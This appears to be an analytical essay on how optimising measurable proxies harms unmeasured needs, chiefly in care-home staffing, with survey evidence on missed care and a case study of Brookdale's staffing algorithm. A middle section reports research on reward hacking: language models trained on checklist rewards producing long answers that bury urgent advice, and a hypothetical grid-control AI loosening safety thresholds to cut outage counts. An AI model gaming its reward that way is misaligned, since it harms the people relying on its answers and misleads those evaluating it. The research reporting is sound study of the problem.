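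Anyone who follows only the score will see steady progress from 50 to 100. She will also be better off in the first few weeks, so an early visit can be falsely reassuring. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their example, the system that recommends content to users. They tried every pair of its four attributes as the proxy, and each time optimisation eventually left utility below its starting level.

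Whether she ends up worse off than before depends on where she starts. With 36 minutes of care and 64 of company, her welfare is 20.0, the same as with 100 minutes of care and no company. If she had started with less than 36 minutes of care, she would end up better off even after losing all her company. Theorem 1 still holds in that case, since company goes to zero, but optimising a measure that leaves out one need can greatly help a person whose other needs were going unmet.

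### When the aim is to pay for fewer hours

Few facilities try to give as many minutes of personal care as possible. A manager with a budget has a different problem, which is to cover the listed minutes as cheaply as possible. Write m₁ to mₙ for the listed minutes of each element of care and H for the minutes of staff time that the facility pays for. The problem is then to

minimise H, subject to H ≥ m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.

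Setting H equal to the sum gives the lowest bill the rule allows. If H is larger, the manager can remove a paid minute without breaking the rule, and the bill falls. In this form of the problem, everything above the sum is slack that only adds to the bill, and cutting it is the only way to improve the result.

In economics, a shadow price is the amount by which the best achievable result changes when a requirement tightens by one unit. If a resident needs one more minute of listed care, the cheapest roster costs one more minute's wages, which is the shadow price of that care. If she needs one more minute of company, the cheapest roster stays the same because the tool doesn't list company, so the shadow price is zero. The same would be true of any unlisted need, however urgent, so the zero isn't evidence that company isn't worth paying for.

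Scheduling workers in whole shifts complicates this a little. In the Oregon example from the first section, the five workers supply 46 minutes more than the assessed care takes, so an extra 20 minutes of listed care requires no extra staff time. A determined manager can still eliminate this surplus by giving the fifth worker a shorter shift, with 6 hours and 44 minutes of care time instead of 7.5 hours, or by admitting a resident whose listed care takes 46 minutes.

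This form of the problem is worse for the resident than the earlier one. Suppose that 50 of the woman's 100 minutes are on the list. A manager who minimises paid time keeps those 50 and cuts the rest. Her care is unchanged, but she loses all 50 minutes of company, and her welfare drops from 21.2 to 14.1 without rising at any point. When a facility maximises care, she at least gets longer showers in exchange for the lost company, but here she gets no extra care. The money saved may do some good elsewhere, for instance by holding down fees, and a full account of the true objective would include that.

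### Workers with several tasks

Economists had made a similar argument about paid workers three decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts, some of them hard to measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would focus on what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and clear speech and writing.

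In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. Effort is a strain, so the worker adds it to a task until the bonus for a little more only just makes up for the added strain. If the strain depends only on total effort, a little more effort adds the same strain whichever task it goes to. The worker will then do two tasks only if both pay the same for a little more effort. An employer who cannot measure one of them pays no bonus for it, and so must pay no bonus for the other either to get any of the unmeasured task done.

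Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those. The best contract of the kind they consider pays a flat sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk and would respond readily to a bonus. They offered this result as a reason why so many contracts contain no bonuses at all, which earlier theory had struggled to explain.

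The best evidence of this in care homes comes from the United States, where the government began publishing nursing homes' scores on some quality measures. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that scores then improved on the published measures and got worse on unpublished ones. It found no evidence that the homes had cut inputs to quality, which suggests that they moved effort from one kind of care to another. In testimony to the Senate's committee on aging, Lu (2023) compared this to "teaching to the test". However, Lu could detect the decline only because somebody was still recording the unpublished measures, and no score would have shown it if residents had also lost some company in those years.

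Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*). Paying a bonus for each piece increased the number workers made but lowered the quality. This is stronger evidence about cause than Lu's because the researchers introduced the bonus themselves, but factory work is very different from looking after people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. Hiring an activity director comes close to this, because the job consists mostly of work that a staffing tool doesn't time. Conversation then doesn't have to compete with the bathing schedule for the same worker's time. But this division doesn't protect the director's job, because a manager who staffs strictly to the tool's total would count the director's whole salary as slack.

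### An experiment with trained language models

Experiments on AI models can test the argument more directly, because researchers choose exactly what to reward and can score anything else afterwards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with a weighted checklist as the reward, as Mahmoud and colleagues did in the experiment from the first section. Afterwards the researchers also scored the answers against criteria that doctors had written and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the decision right for the person asking, for example by saying clearly that she needs emergency care.

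The smaller model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on checklists of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the doctors' criteria. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. The same pattern appeared with both models and in every repetition of the training.

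To find out what raised the reward, the researchers also altered the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, imitating what trained models do. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it.

Researchers disagree about what this shows. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiment to what the checklists left out. Most of the weight went to criteria for what an answer should contain. During training, the share of these criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria against errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a model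 that misses the crucial decision make up the points with easier criteria. When the researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, they recovered about a third of the loss.

That leaves two thirds. Their full method also gives each group a description of a failure that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care, which in effect adds some of what the checklists had omitted. The smaller model then scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Omission and addition probably both contributed. The comparison slightly favours the untrained model, because its high score came partly from cautious answers that met few of the checklist's requirements. Language models also did all the scoring. The reversal did not appear in writing and dialogue, where judges who saw no checklist preferred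 the trained model.

The point about addition also applies to staffing totals, because they are sums. A roster can match the total even if the time allotted for one resident's shower is spent on another's housekeeping. A listed need counts towards the number of staff required, but listing it does not ensure that anybody meets it.

### Needs that staff meet during listed tasks

A care worker can talk to a resident while helping her wash. The exchange proof fails in this case, because cutting the conversation frees no time for anything else. In the model, C no longer rises with company.

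Suppose, in the 100-minute example, that every ten minutes of personal care also provide one minute of company. Spending all 100 minutes on personal care then gives her a welfare of 23.2, compared with 21.6 for the even split and 23.3 for the best possible split, so optimising care alone does her almost no harm. The company she gets during care helps less if the manager is cutting paid time instead. With 50 minutes of care and no slack, her welfare is 16.4, which is higher than the 14.1 she would have without that company but lower than the 21.6 she had before the cuts.

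Holmstrom and Milgrom's mathematics also covers this case. In the teaching example, the best bonus for the measured task rises and falls with B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more of the measured and unmeasured tasks, C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ is how much harder each task becomes as more of the other is done. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, possibly below zero. A larger bonus is worth paying when doing one task makes the other easier, because C₁₂ is then negative. On this reasoning, an employer could safely reward staff for bathing residents if bathing made conversation easier.

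If a shower takes 20 minutes in silence and 25 with a proper conversation, and the tool allows 20, the extra five minutes come out of slack, like any other time spent keeping residents company. A facility that times its fastest workers and enters their figures will squeeze out the conversation without anyone deciding to. A resident who washes and dresses by herself also gains nothing from conversation during care. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI systems and reaches the same conclusion in general terms. An unmeasured quality can benefit from effort on a measured one, but it still gets too little effort if the two are only loosely connected.

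### Staff who care without being paid to

Many care workers sit with a lonely resident because they think it is right, and both economic models allow for this motive. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point and will do that much for a flat wage. Up to that point, they don't mind how they divide their time, so they will follow the employer's wishes. A bonus for one task gives them a reason to favour it over the others.

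Wang and Huang model behaviour as driven partly by the measure, with weight λ, and partly by the true objective, with weight 1 − λ. A listed need gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the reward for it and w is its true worth. An unlisted need gets only (1 − λ)w. They proved that, for any λ between 0 and 1, an unlisted need never gets more effort than it should and usually gets less. It still gets some effort if the first few minutes spent on it are valuable enough.

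In the 100-minute example, suppose the reward for personal care matches its true weight of 2 and the worker is half moved by the measure, so λ is 0.5. The worker then acts as if the welfare of the person receiving care were 2√x + ½√y, and gives her about 94 minutes of personal care and 6 of company. That is less than the 20 minutes of company in the best split, but her welfare is still 21.8, higher than at the even split. If λ is 0.9, she gets about 15 seconds of company. In this model, even a modest concern for her actual welfare helps her considerably, but most of the benefit disappears once the measure dominates.

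All of this assumes that the worker has 100 minutes to divide. If a manager has already cut the roster to the listed total, a worker who wants to sit with the woman for half an hour must rush somebody's shower, miss a break or stay after the shift. Conscientious staff can counteract a bad incentive in their own pay much more easily than a roster with no slack.

### Weak optimisation

The exchange proof describes where an optimiser ends up, but many managers stop before that point, when the roster looks reasonable or the regulator is satisfied. In the 100-minute example, a facility that raised personal care from 50 minutes to 80 and then stopped would only have helped the woman.

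Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a similar result in their Theorem 3. Small steps that raise the proxy also raise true utility if two conditions hold. The proxy must consist of the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state, and the optimiser must waste nothing, so that whatever it takes from an omitted attribute goes to a listed one. At the even split, personal care has twice the sensitivity of company, so the first condition holds there. The guarantee applies only near the starting point, so their remedies either revise the proxy as things change or hold the omitted attributes fixed.

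Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more alarming claim about strong optimisation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider objectives that judge an AI system only by outcomes, and their model doesn't use a list of attributes. The system knows how its actions lead to outcomes and chooses the plan with the highest proxy reward. They compare it with a system that acts without this knowledge, which achieves little but also does little harm. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between that baseline and the much worse results of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal.

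Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain to be safe. The limit is the product of two quantities. One reflects how much information it takes to pick out a single safe outcome. The other reflects how many safe outcomes the proxy has to cover, since most will turn out to be unattainable. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. In another example, a system that runs an electricity grid is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which risks a much larger blackout.

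The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption only for outcomes in the same cluster. The assumption fits staffing poorly. Two rosters that differ by ten minutes are almost equally good, so a manager can learn a lot about both from a simple measure, and has only a few dozen plausible rosters to choose from. The paper supports the general point that a better optimiser makes a flawed objective more dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect catastrophe from a care home's staffing spreadsheet.

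They also proved what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than the uninformed baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed plans turn out better than others. This proves that a suitable proxy exists, but not that an existing proxy will help if it is optimised less.

A railway example from Cross and colleagues shows the difference. An AI system controls two switches, which allow four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the system gives them the same scores. The fourth makes two trains collide. People value it at 0, but the system scores it at 1.0. If the system chose at random, the average value to people would be 0.50. If it instead favours higher scores, choosing each setting with a probability proportional to e^(k × score), where k is the strength of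 optimisation, the average is 0.49 at k = 1 and 0.26 at k = 10. Even the gentlest optimisation does slight harm here, because high scores don't go with high value to begin with. Likewise, if the woman starts at 80 minutes of care or more, the first minute moved from company to care already makes her worse off.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. In one run by Mahmoud and colleagues, scores on an independent medical test rose until step 200 of training, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450 while the training reward kept climbing. Stopping early would have helped, but that run used the weak judge, so the decline may have had little to do with omissions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a penalty that holds the model close to its untrained behaviour, the kind of restraint Goldilocks' Law describes. Strengthening the penalty restored the score on the doctors' criteria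 only when it was strong enough that the model stopped learning. For that reward, the researchers found no middle setting that kept the gains and avoided the harm.

Restraint works differently again when a manager is cutting paid hours down to a listed total. Every cut harms the resident from the start, so stopping halfway only limits her loss. If she has 50 listed minutes and 50 minutes of company, removing 25 minutes of company lowers her welfare from 21.2 to 19.1. She keeps the other 25 only as long as nobody looks for further savings.

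## Which care is dropped first when staff run short?

When a shift has no staff to spare, those on duty have to decide what care to leave out. Researchers use the term "missed care" for necessary care that staff omit or delay, in part or in whole. Hospital nurses most often report giving up time to comfort or talk to patients, and much less often report skipping treatments or pain relief. There is less evidence from care homes, but it shows a similar pattern. How much staffing tools contribute is less clear, because a staff shortage alone could produce the same pattern.

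### How researchers measure missed care

Most studies use one of three questionnaires. RN4CAST comes from a European project on forecasting the need for nurses. The nursing researcher Beatrice Kalisch and her colleagues developed MISSCARE. BERNCA stands for the Basel Extent of Rationing of Nursing Care.

| Survey | What nurses report | Period | Items | Most often missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN4CAST | Which tasks were necessary but left undone for lack of time | Most recent shift | 13 | Comforting or talking with patients |
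| MISSCARE | How often all the ward's staff, including themselves, miss each task | None stated | 24 | Helping patients walk |
| BERNCA (revised) | How often they failed to carry out each necessary task | Last seven working days | 32 | Emotional and psychological support |

Griffiths, Recio‐Saucedo and colleagues (2018) worked out these rankings in *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, a review of 18 studies of hospital wards. The RN4CAST ranking averages five studies and the MISSCARE ranking six, but the BERNCA ranking comes from a single Swiss study.

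The comparison uses ranks because the surveys' percentages mean different things. On RN4CAST, a nurse who skips one necessary conversation on one shift can report it as missed care. In the Swiss study, the 41% figure for emotional support counts only nurses who withheld it sometimes or often over seven working days. On MISSCARE, nurses also report on care missed by colleagues whose work they may not have seen.

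Across the three surveys, nurses reported leaving planning and communication undone more often than clinical care. MISSCARE fits this pattern least well, because emotional support ranked tenth of its 24 items, behind mouth care, turning patients in bed and feeding patients while the food is warm.

### What goes first, and what goes next

The largest set of survey responses comes from *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of nursing care left undone in European hospitals* (Ausserhofer, Zander and colleagues, 2013), which used RN4CAST data from 33,659 nurses in 488 hospitals across 12 countries, collected mostly in 2009 and 2010. In the average hospital, 53% of nurses had left out comforting or talking with patients on their last shift, and about 40% had left out teaching patients and families. Only 10% had left out pain management, and 9% had left out treatments and procedures.

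Conversation was the most commonly missed task in nine of the 12 countries. In Spain and Poland, it was teaching patients and families. Nurses in Greece missed the most tasks, an average of 5.8 of the 13, and mouth care, turning patients and skin care were all more commonly missed there than conversation. Nurses who are very short of time evidently don't always protect physical care.

The review by Griffiths and colleagues gives the range for missed conversation as 46% of nurses in England to 82% in Germany, but the study it cites for the 46% is Swedish. The English figure was 66%, as Ball, Murrells and colleagues (2013), in *‘Care left undone’ during nursing shifts*, found when they surveyed 2,917 nurses on 401 wards. They also broke the answers down by the number of patients each registered nurse had:

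| Task missed on the last shift | Up to 6.13 patients per nurse | 11.67 or more patients per nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting or talking with patients | 56% | 71% |
| Adequate surveillance of patients | 22% | 44% |
| Mouth care | 22% | 33% |
| Giving medication on time | 17% | 29% |
| Pain management | 6% | 5% |

Even on the best-staffed shifts, more than half of the nurses left conversation with patients undone. That share rose to 69% at around eight patients per nurse and then barely increased. The share who missed surveillance, or watching for signs that a patient is getting worse, started much lower but doubled as staffing fell. So nurses drop conversation first, but when a ward is badly short of staff, more of them also miss care that could prevent a death. After allowing for differences between wards and in patients' needs, Ball and colleagues still found a link between staffing and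 missing both tasks, but not between staffing and late medication.

Fourteen of the 18 studies in the 2018 review linked lower staffing to more missed care. Seven of the 18 used data from the same RN4CAST project, so the evidence is less independent than the count suggests. All 18 surveyed people at one point in time, so they can't rule out that poor management caused both the low staffing and the missed care. They also relied on respondents' memory and judgement, and none checked the answers against records of care. The two studies that asked patients gave weaker results. In one, patients on better-staffed wards reported slightly more timely care but no less missed care overall.

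Low staffing may cause some missed care, but Griffiths and colleagues conclude that it can't account for most of it. In England, 78% of nurses on the best-staffed shifts had missed at least one task, compared with 89% on the worst-staffed. In the European data, missed care was most strongly associated with the quality of the working environment, including management and relations with doctors. A third of nurses also said they often did work that needs no nursing training, such as collecting food trays, and hospitals where this was common had more missed care.

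### Newer surveys of hospitals

More recent surveys show the same pattern. Pragosa, Roque and colleagues (2026), in *Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services*, compared answers from 390 emergency nurses in 2018 and 434 in 2022. Comforting and talking with patients was among the most commonly missed tasks in both years. Nurses missed an average of 5.37 of the 13 tasks in 2018 and 5.90 in 2022, and only about 6% in each year finished all 13. The two surveys had different volunteers, so the increase may not be a trend. Only the nurses who said their workplace resembled an inpatient ward, a little under half, answered these questions.

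The wording of a list and the way researchers count the answers can change the ranking. In a South Korean survey, *Association between nurse turnover and missed nursing care in acute care hospitals*, emotional support came fifth, with 50.5% of nurses reporting that staff missed it at least occasionally. The percentages leave out nurses who marked a task "not applicable", which a third did for bathing and skin care but only 5% did for emotional support. Counting every nurse who answered would put emotional support second, at 48%, behind turning patients, at 54%.

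Priorities also differ between countries. Swiss nursing students in *Nursing students' perspectives on implicit rationing of nursing care* most often rationed emotional and psychosocial support, whereas Turkish students most often rationed sponge baths. Nurses in Slovakia, Poland and the Czech Republic reported rationing conversation more than bathing, feeding or mouth care, according to *Professional, social, and demographic correlates of nursing care rationing*.

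Connolly, Matthews and Kirwan (2025), in *Nurses’ and older patients’ perspectives on missed nursing care*, surveyed 151 nurses and 145 patients aged 65 or over in a large Irish hospital in 2024. Both groups said staff often missed help with moving about: 42% of nurses reported it, and 39% of patients said they did not usually get help with walking. They differed more on mouth care, which 42% of nurses and 64% of patients reported as missed. Only about 16% of eligible nurses replied, and ward managers helped to choose the patients.

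The version of MISSCARE that the Irish nurses completed had 18 items, none of them about emotional support. Connolly and colleagues compared it with a standard framework of basic nursing care and found that it covered none of the framework's nine relational elements, such as being compassionate, listening actively and helping patients stay calm. The patients' version covered eight. A hospital that used only the nurses' version could not detect missed emotional care, however little its patients received. Missed-care surveys can omit needs just as staffing tools do, which matters if they are used as an audit.

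### Nursing homes and assisted living

Hospital patients who get little company usually go home within days or weeks, but a care home resident may live with the same staff priorities for years. *Translation, cultural adaptation, and psychometric testing of the measure for unfinished care* describes a 19-item adaptation of BERNCA for nursing homes, with several items about social care.

A Swedish survey, *Prevalence, type, and reasons for missed nursing care in municipality health care*, used an extended version. In nursing homes, 22.8% of respondents said that staff often missed scheduled group activities and 19.7% said so of scheduled one-to-one activities, compared with 9.2% for mouth care and 3.3% for help with eating. Staff dropped these activities first even though they were already scheduled, so adding companionship to a staffing tool's list might not protect it either.

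In interviews for *Legitimizing neglect*, Norwegian nursing-home staff ranked needs by how serious and immediate the consequences of neglect seemed, with life-preserving tasks at the top. A practical nurse who had to give out medicine on three wards in one night said that hearing aids and glasses were not a priority. That was probably right that night, but a resident without her hearing aid finds it harder to join in conversation. A care worker interviewed for *How do care home staff understand, manage and respond to agitation* similarly put freedom from pain first, then drink, food and comfort, and ranked a resident who wanted companionship below people with "real needs".

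Residents notice when staff don't stop to talk. In interviews conducted during the pandemic for *Residents’ experiences of encounters with staff and communication in nursing homes*, one resident said that staff talked while they were doing things but never just sat and talked. Another said that nobody came in for a chat in the quiet hours between meals. The staff may have been busy elsewhere, but some homes may also have quiet periods and no habit of using them for company.

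Social services directors in American nursing homes only partly blame staffing for residents' unmet social and emotional needs. *Barriers to Meeting the Social and Emotional Needs of Nursing Home Residents* (Roberts and Bern-Klug, 2020) reports a 2019 national survey of these directors. They named too few nurse aides as a major barrier more often than anything else, but only 31% did so. In addition, 29% said they had to do work other people could do, and 23% said that admitting and discharging short-stay patients took time away from long-stay residents.

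There is less research on assisted living, where Oregon requires its tool. Kemp and Morgan (2025) interviewed 77 staff in eight communities around Atlanta for *A Lot of People Can't Do This*, and most described continuing problems with workload. The interviews covered staff's experience of the job and did not measure which tasks they missed. The closest evidence comes from nursing homes, but their residents generally need more physical care, which probably leaves staff even less time to keep them company.

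### Is it sound triage?

A nurse with ten minutes left and two patients waiting, one for an antibiotic and one for a chat, should give the antibiotic. Griffiths and colleagues accept that nurses may neglect conversation for such sound clinical reasons. If so, some of the missed conversation recorded in the surveys reflects good judgement under pressure.

However, triage can't fully explain the figures. Mouth care matters to physical health, yet nurses in many countries often miss it. Surveillance should rank near the top in any sensible triage, but 35% of English nurses had not managed enough of it. Triage is also meant for temporary shortages. Putting conversation last is reasonable on one bad shift, but if staff do so on every shift, that need always goes unmet. A resident who has had no company for a month arguably has a stronger claim to the next free half-hour than she had on the first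 day, but a shift-by-shift ranking doesn't reflect that.

Researchers have suggested other reasons why conversation goes first. *The impact of “missed nursing care” or “care not done” on adults* points out that nurses are less likely to miss tasks that doctors have ordered. The Irish nurses seldom reported missing blood-sugar or vital-sign checks, and Connolly and colleagues suggest this is because staff routinely write these checks down and managers audit them. A gap in those records is easy to see, but a chart doesn't show a missed conversation.

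Ausserhofer and colleagues think that nurses also drop tasks whose length is hard to predict. A nurse with ten minutes to spare hesitates to start a conversation because it might take longer, and the designer of a staffing tool finds it hard to assign minutes to keeping patients company for the same reason. A tool can therefore omit company, and a nurse can skip it, without either omission causing the other.

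### The tool or the shortage?

*Adaptation, modification, and psychometric assessment of a Norwegian version* distinguishes implicit rationing, in which staff make ad hoc choices on the job, from explicit rationing, in which policies and budgets set the priorities. The surveys measure the implicit kind. A staffing tool that allots no time for keeping residents company comes closer to the explicit kind, because it leaves that time out of the budget before the shift starts. If the argument from optimisation is right, residents will lose this company in homes that staff strictly to such a tool. But nurses with too little time would probably drop it even without the tool.

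The European results make it unlikely that tools are the main cause. Conversation with patients was the care most often missed in nine countries with very different health systems, and the triage explanation doesn't require a tool. Staffing also varied greatly. Norway had 5.2 patients per nurse, and 39% of nurses left conversation undone, while Germany had 12.7 patients per nurse, and 81% did. But Ausserhofer and colleagues don't report which hospitals used a staffing tool, so we can't tell from their data whether having one made things better or worse.

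A staffing tool could do harm by leaving staff too little time, or by leading them to spend less of the time they have on anything unlisted. To separate the two, researchers could take homes whose tool has no line for company and randomly assign each to get a line for it, an extra half-hour of staff time per resident, both, or neither. If residents got more company wherever there was extra time, with or without the new line, the shortage was the problem. If the line helped even without extra time, staff had been neglecting company because it wasn't listed. The researchers should ask residents how much company they got, because staff would know what their home had received.

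A tool could also create the shortage if managers cut the roster to the total hours it calculates. Comparing homes with equal staff hours would hide this effect, because the harm comes from the cut in hours. To detect it, researchers would have to randomly assign homes to set staff hours with a tool or by professional judgement, then compare the hours and the missed care. A cheaper but weaker option would be to compare the change in missed care in Oregon's facilities after the 2022 requirement with the change over the same years in a state without such a rule.

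None of the 18 studies in the 2018 review compared wards that used a staffing tool with wards that didn't, and the later review of staffing tools found no trials that did. The closest evidence is the 81-ward test of the Safer Nursing Care Tool, in which nurses reported more care undone when staffing fell below the tool's figure. But the researchers applied the same tool to every ward, so the result is evidence about short staffing and doesn't show whether the wards would have done better with another tool or with none.

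### What harm comes of it

*What impact does nursing care left undone have on patient outcomes?* (Recio‐Saucedo, Dall'Ora and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 14 studies of missed care in general. Four found that patients were less satisfied where nurses missed more care. Several linked missed care to infections, falls or medication errors. But the same nurses had often reported both the missed care and the harm, and an unhappy nurse may report more of each. Studies that used clinical records gave mixed results. Of three studies of deaths, two found no link. The third found 51% higher odds of dying in the Swiss hospital with the most rationing of care than in comparable hospitals.

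Few of the results concern emotional care specifically. In 63 American nursing homes, more residents had urinary infections where nurses more often missed comforting and talking with them. The same was true where nurses gave medication late or watched residents too little, so missed conversation may only reflect short staffing. In 155 Swiss nursing homes, care workers who reported more rationing of social care were less likely to rate their home's quality highly. The odds ratio was 0.80, a much weaker association than the 0.34 for rationing of physical care and monitoring (1 would mean no association). Social care may matter less to quality, or staff may give it less weight when judging quality, as they do when deciding what to skip.

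Griffiths and colleagues consider talking and comfort important to patients whether or not they prevent deaths. On that view, the main harm of leaving them out is that patients are lonely, frightened or unhappy. The 14 studies mostly measured infections, falls, pressure ulcers, medication errors, readmissions, deaths, and ratings of satisfaction or quality. None measured loneliness or depression.

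## What happened when Brookdale staffed its homes by algorithm?

Surveys of missed care seldom record how the employer set its staffing levels, but reporters, former employees and plaintiffs have publicly described the method used by Brookdale Senior Living, the largest operator of assisted living in the United States. Brookdale called it Service Alignment. Like Oregon's tool, it added up the minutes of care that residents were assessed to need and converted the total into a number of staff.

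The fullest account is *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff*, by Douglas MacMillan and Christopher Rowland of the Washington Post, published in April 2024. They drew on court records, internal documents and interviews with more than 35 current and former employees, according to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication. These sources differ in strength. A company document can show what head office wanted, a former manager's testimony describes the homes that person knew, and a claim in a lawsuit remains an allegation until proven. Brookdale disputes the Post's account.

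### From stopwatches to staffing plans

The system came from another assisted living company, Alterra Healthcare. In the early 2000s, its executives timed care workers with stopwatches on tasks ranging from making beds to changing soiled briefs. The Post says the executives wanted to raise revenue and cut costs. Brookdale says the purpose was to identify best practices for meeting residents' needs.

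Brookdale later acquired the system and began introducing it in all its buildings in 2013. The company's calls with investors are the best record of what it hoped to gain. In May 2013, it presented closer matching of labour to requirements as one of several cost controls, aimed particularly at its larger communities (Brookdale Senior Living, *Q1 2013 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2013). In August, the finance chief, Mark Ohlendorf, described systems that assessed residents' needs, created staffing plans and matched staff to them (Brookdale Senior Living, *Q2 2013 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2013). In November, the chief executive, Andrew Smith, called Service Alignment a process that "benchmarks our labor standards", first to ensure quality and second to provide it efficiently (Brookdale Senior Living, *Q3 2013 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2013). On the same call, Ohlendorf ranked its savings ahead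 of lower health insurance claims among the reasons costs had grown so slowly.

Smith's best-known remark about the system is that it was meant to make sure Brookdale didn't overstaff. NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2024) calls this "one of the main goals". The remark appears in Brookdale Senior Living's *Q4 2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014), but there Smith called avoiding overstaffing "a secondary goal" and the system "first and foremost a quality tool", so the shortened quotation is unfair to him. However, he was correcting the emphasis of Ohlendorf's previous answer, which had ended on savings, and neither man gave investors a measure of quality that the system had improved.

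The savings were small on average. Ohlendorf said labour costs in the last quarter of 2013 were 1.3% higher than a year earlier, and he assumed for the sake of discussion that rates had risen by about 2.5%. If he meant rates of pay, paid hours must have fallen by a little over 1%, and by about 1.5% per resident because Brookdale had also filled more of its units. A home with 40 full-time staff would have lost a little over half a job. These figures cover kitchens and dining rooms as well as care, and an average can hide large cuts in some homes. The Post reported, from documents and interviews, that the algorithm forced many homes to reduce their staff.

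Smith told investors in February 2014 that the rollout was "largely complete", but it continued until 2016, probably because Brookdale merged with a large rival, Emeritus, in 2014. A year after the merger, Brookdale Senior Living (2015) told investors that it could begin to apply Service Alignment now that the work of putting all its communities on the same systems was winding down.

### What the formula missed

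The Post found court records in which managers repeatedly complained that the algorithm underestimated the labour they needed. These complaints don't by themselves prove that the managers were right. The Post's examples are best treated as testimony about particular homes, but they show how adding up task times can underestimate the work required.

One example was a Chicago building with small lifts. Timing how long a worker takes to help somebody dress or wash doesn't capture the wait for a lift. Suppose a lift holds two residents in wheelchairs and a worker, and each round trip takes four minutes. Bringing 30 residents down to a meal would require 15 trips, or an hour of the worker's time. Taking them to and from three meals a day would take six hours, most of a worker's shift. In a one-floor building, the same residents with the same assessments would need none of that lift time.

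At a home in New Port Richey, Florida, the system called for fewer caregivers than there were buildings. A single total in minutes can easily produce this result unless the home plans for each building separately, as Oregon requires. If three buildings each had two hours of assessed care at night, the total of six hours would be less than one worker's shift. Ohlendorf told investors that Brookdale generally needed at least two staff in a community overnight for safety, so this hypothetical home would have two. One building would still be without staff at any given moment, and a resident who fell there would have to wait for somebody to come over.

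Brookdale's overnight minimum set how many staff had to be in the building, but it didn't protect their free time. Ohlendorf explained on the Brookdale Senior Living call that, since most residents were asleep, the company tried to find useful things for night staff to do besides looking after residents directly. He added that residents still had to be safe and cared for. This makes sense as management, but a worker in the middle of other work may take longer to answer a resident's call, and has less reason to sit with someone who can't sleep.

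The system allowed about 20 minutes for a shower, but former managers told the Post that residents with dementia might need two or three times as long. Senior Housing News quotes the Post's explanation that these residents often refuse to undress in front of caregivers they may not remember and need patient guidance. Bathing was already on the system's list, so Brookdale could have corrected the figure by timing more showers. The time it takes to patiently guide a frightened resident is harder to measure, since it depends on who is helping her and how she feels that day.

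The shortfall also affects residents whose own care times were estimated correctly. Suppose a worker has 450 minutes on a shift and 15 residents, each assessed as needing 30 minutes of care, so the plan leaves no spare time. If one resident's shower takes 60 minutes instead of 20, the other 14 lose 40 minutes between them, or nearly three minutes each. If three residents need the longer shower, the other 12 lose 120 minutes between them, or ten minutes each, which is a third of their care.

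In practice, the loss would seldom be spread so evenly. After the first long shower, everyone later in the schedule waits another 40 minutes, and the worker may make up the time by skipping whatever seems least urgent. Evidence from hospitals and nursing homes suggests that this will often be conversation. The worker might also hurry the resident with dementia, which may frighten her and make the shower take even longer.

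If a staffing tool allows 20 minutes for a shower, and ten residents with dementia each take 40 minutes on the same day, the home is short by 200 minutes of staff time. If each takes an hour, it is short by 400 minutes, almost a full shift. A memory care unit, where every resident has dementia, would be short every day if its allowance came from timing people without dementia.

### What management did with the figure

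A formula with these gaps would do less harm if managers could freely add staff. The Post reported several practices that made adding staff harder, none of which Service Alignment's calculations required.

When the algorithm recommended more staff, Brookdale sometimes capped the increase at two full-time employees, according to documents and interviews that the paper cited. Adding one worker to every shift in a home with three shifts a day means filling 21 shifts a week. Two employees who each work five shifts fill ten. A home whose residents needed one more worker at all hours would therefore have got less than half of what the formula recommended.

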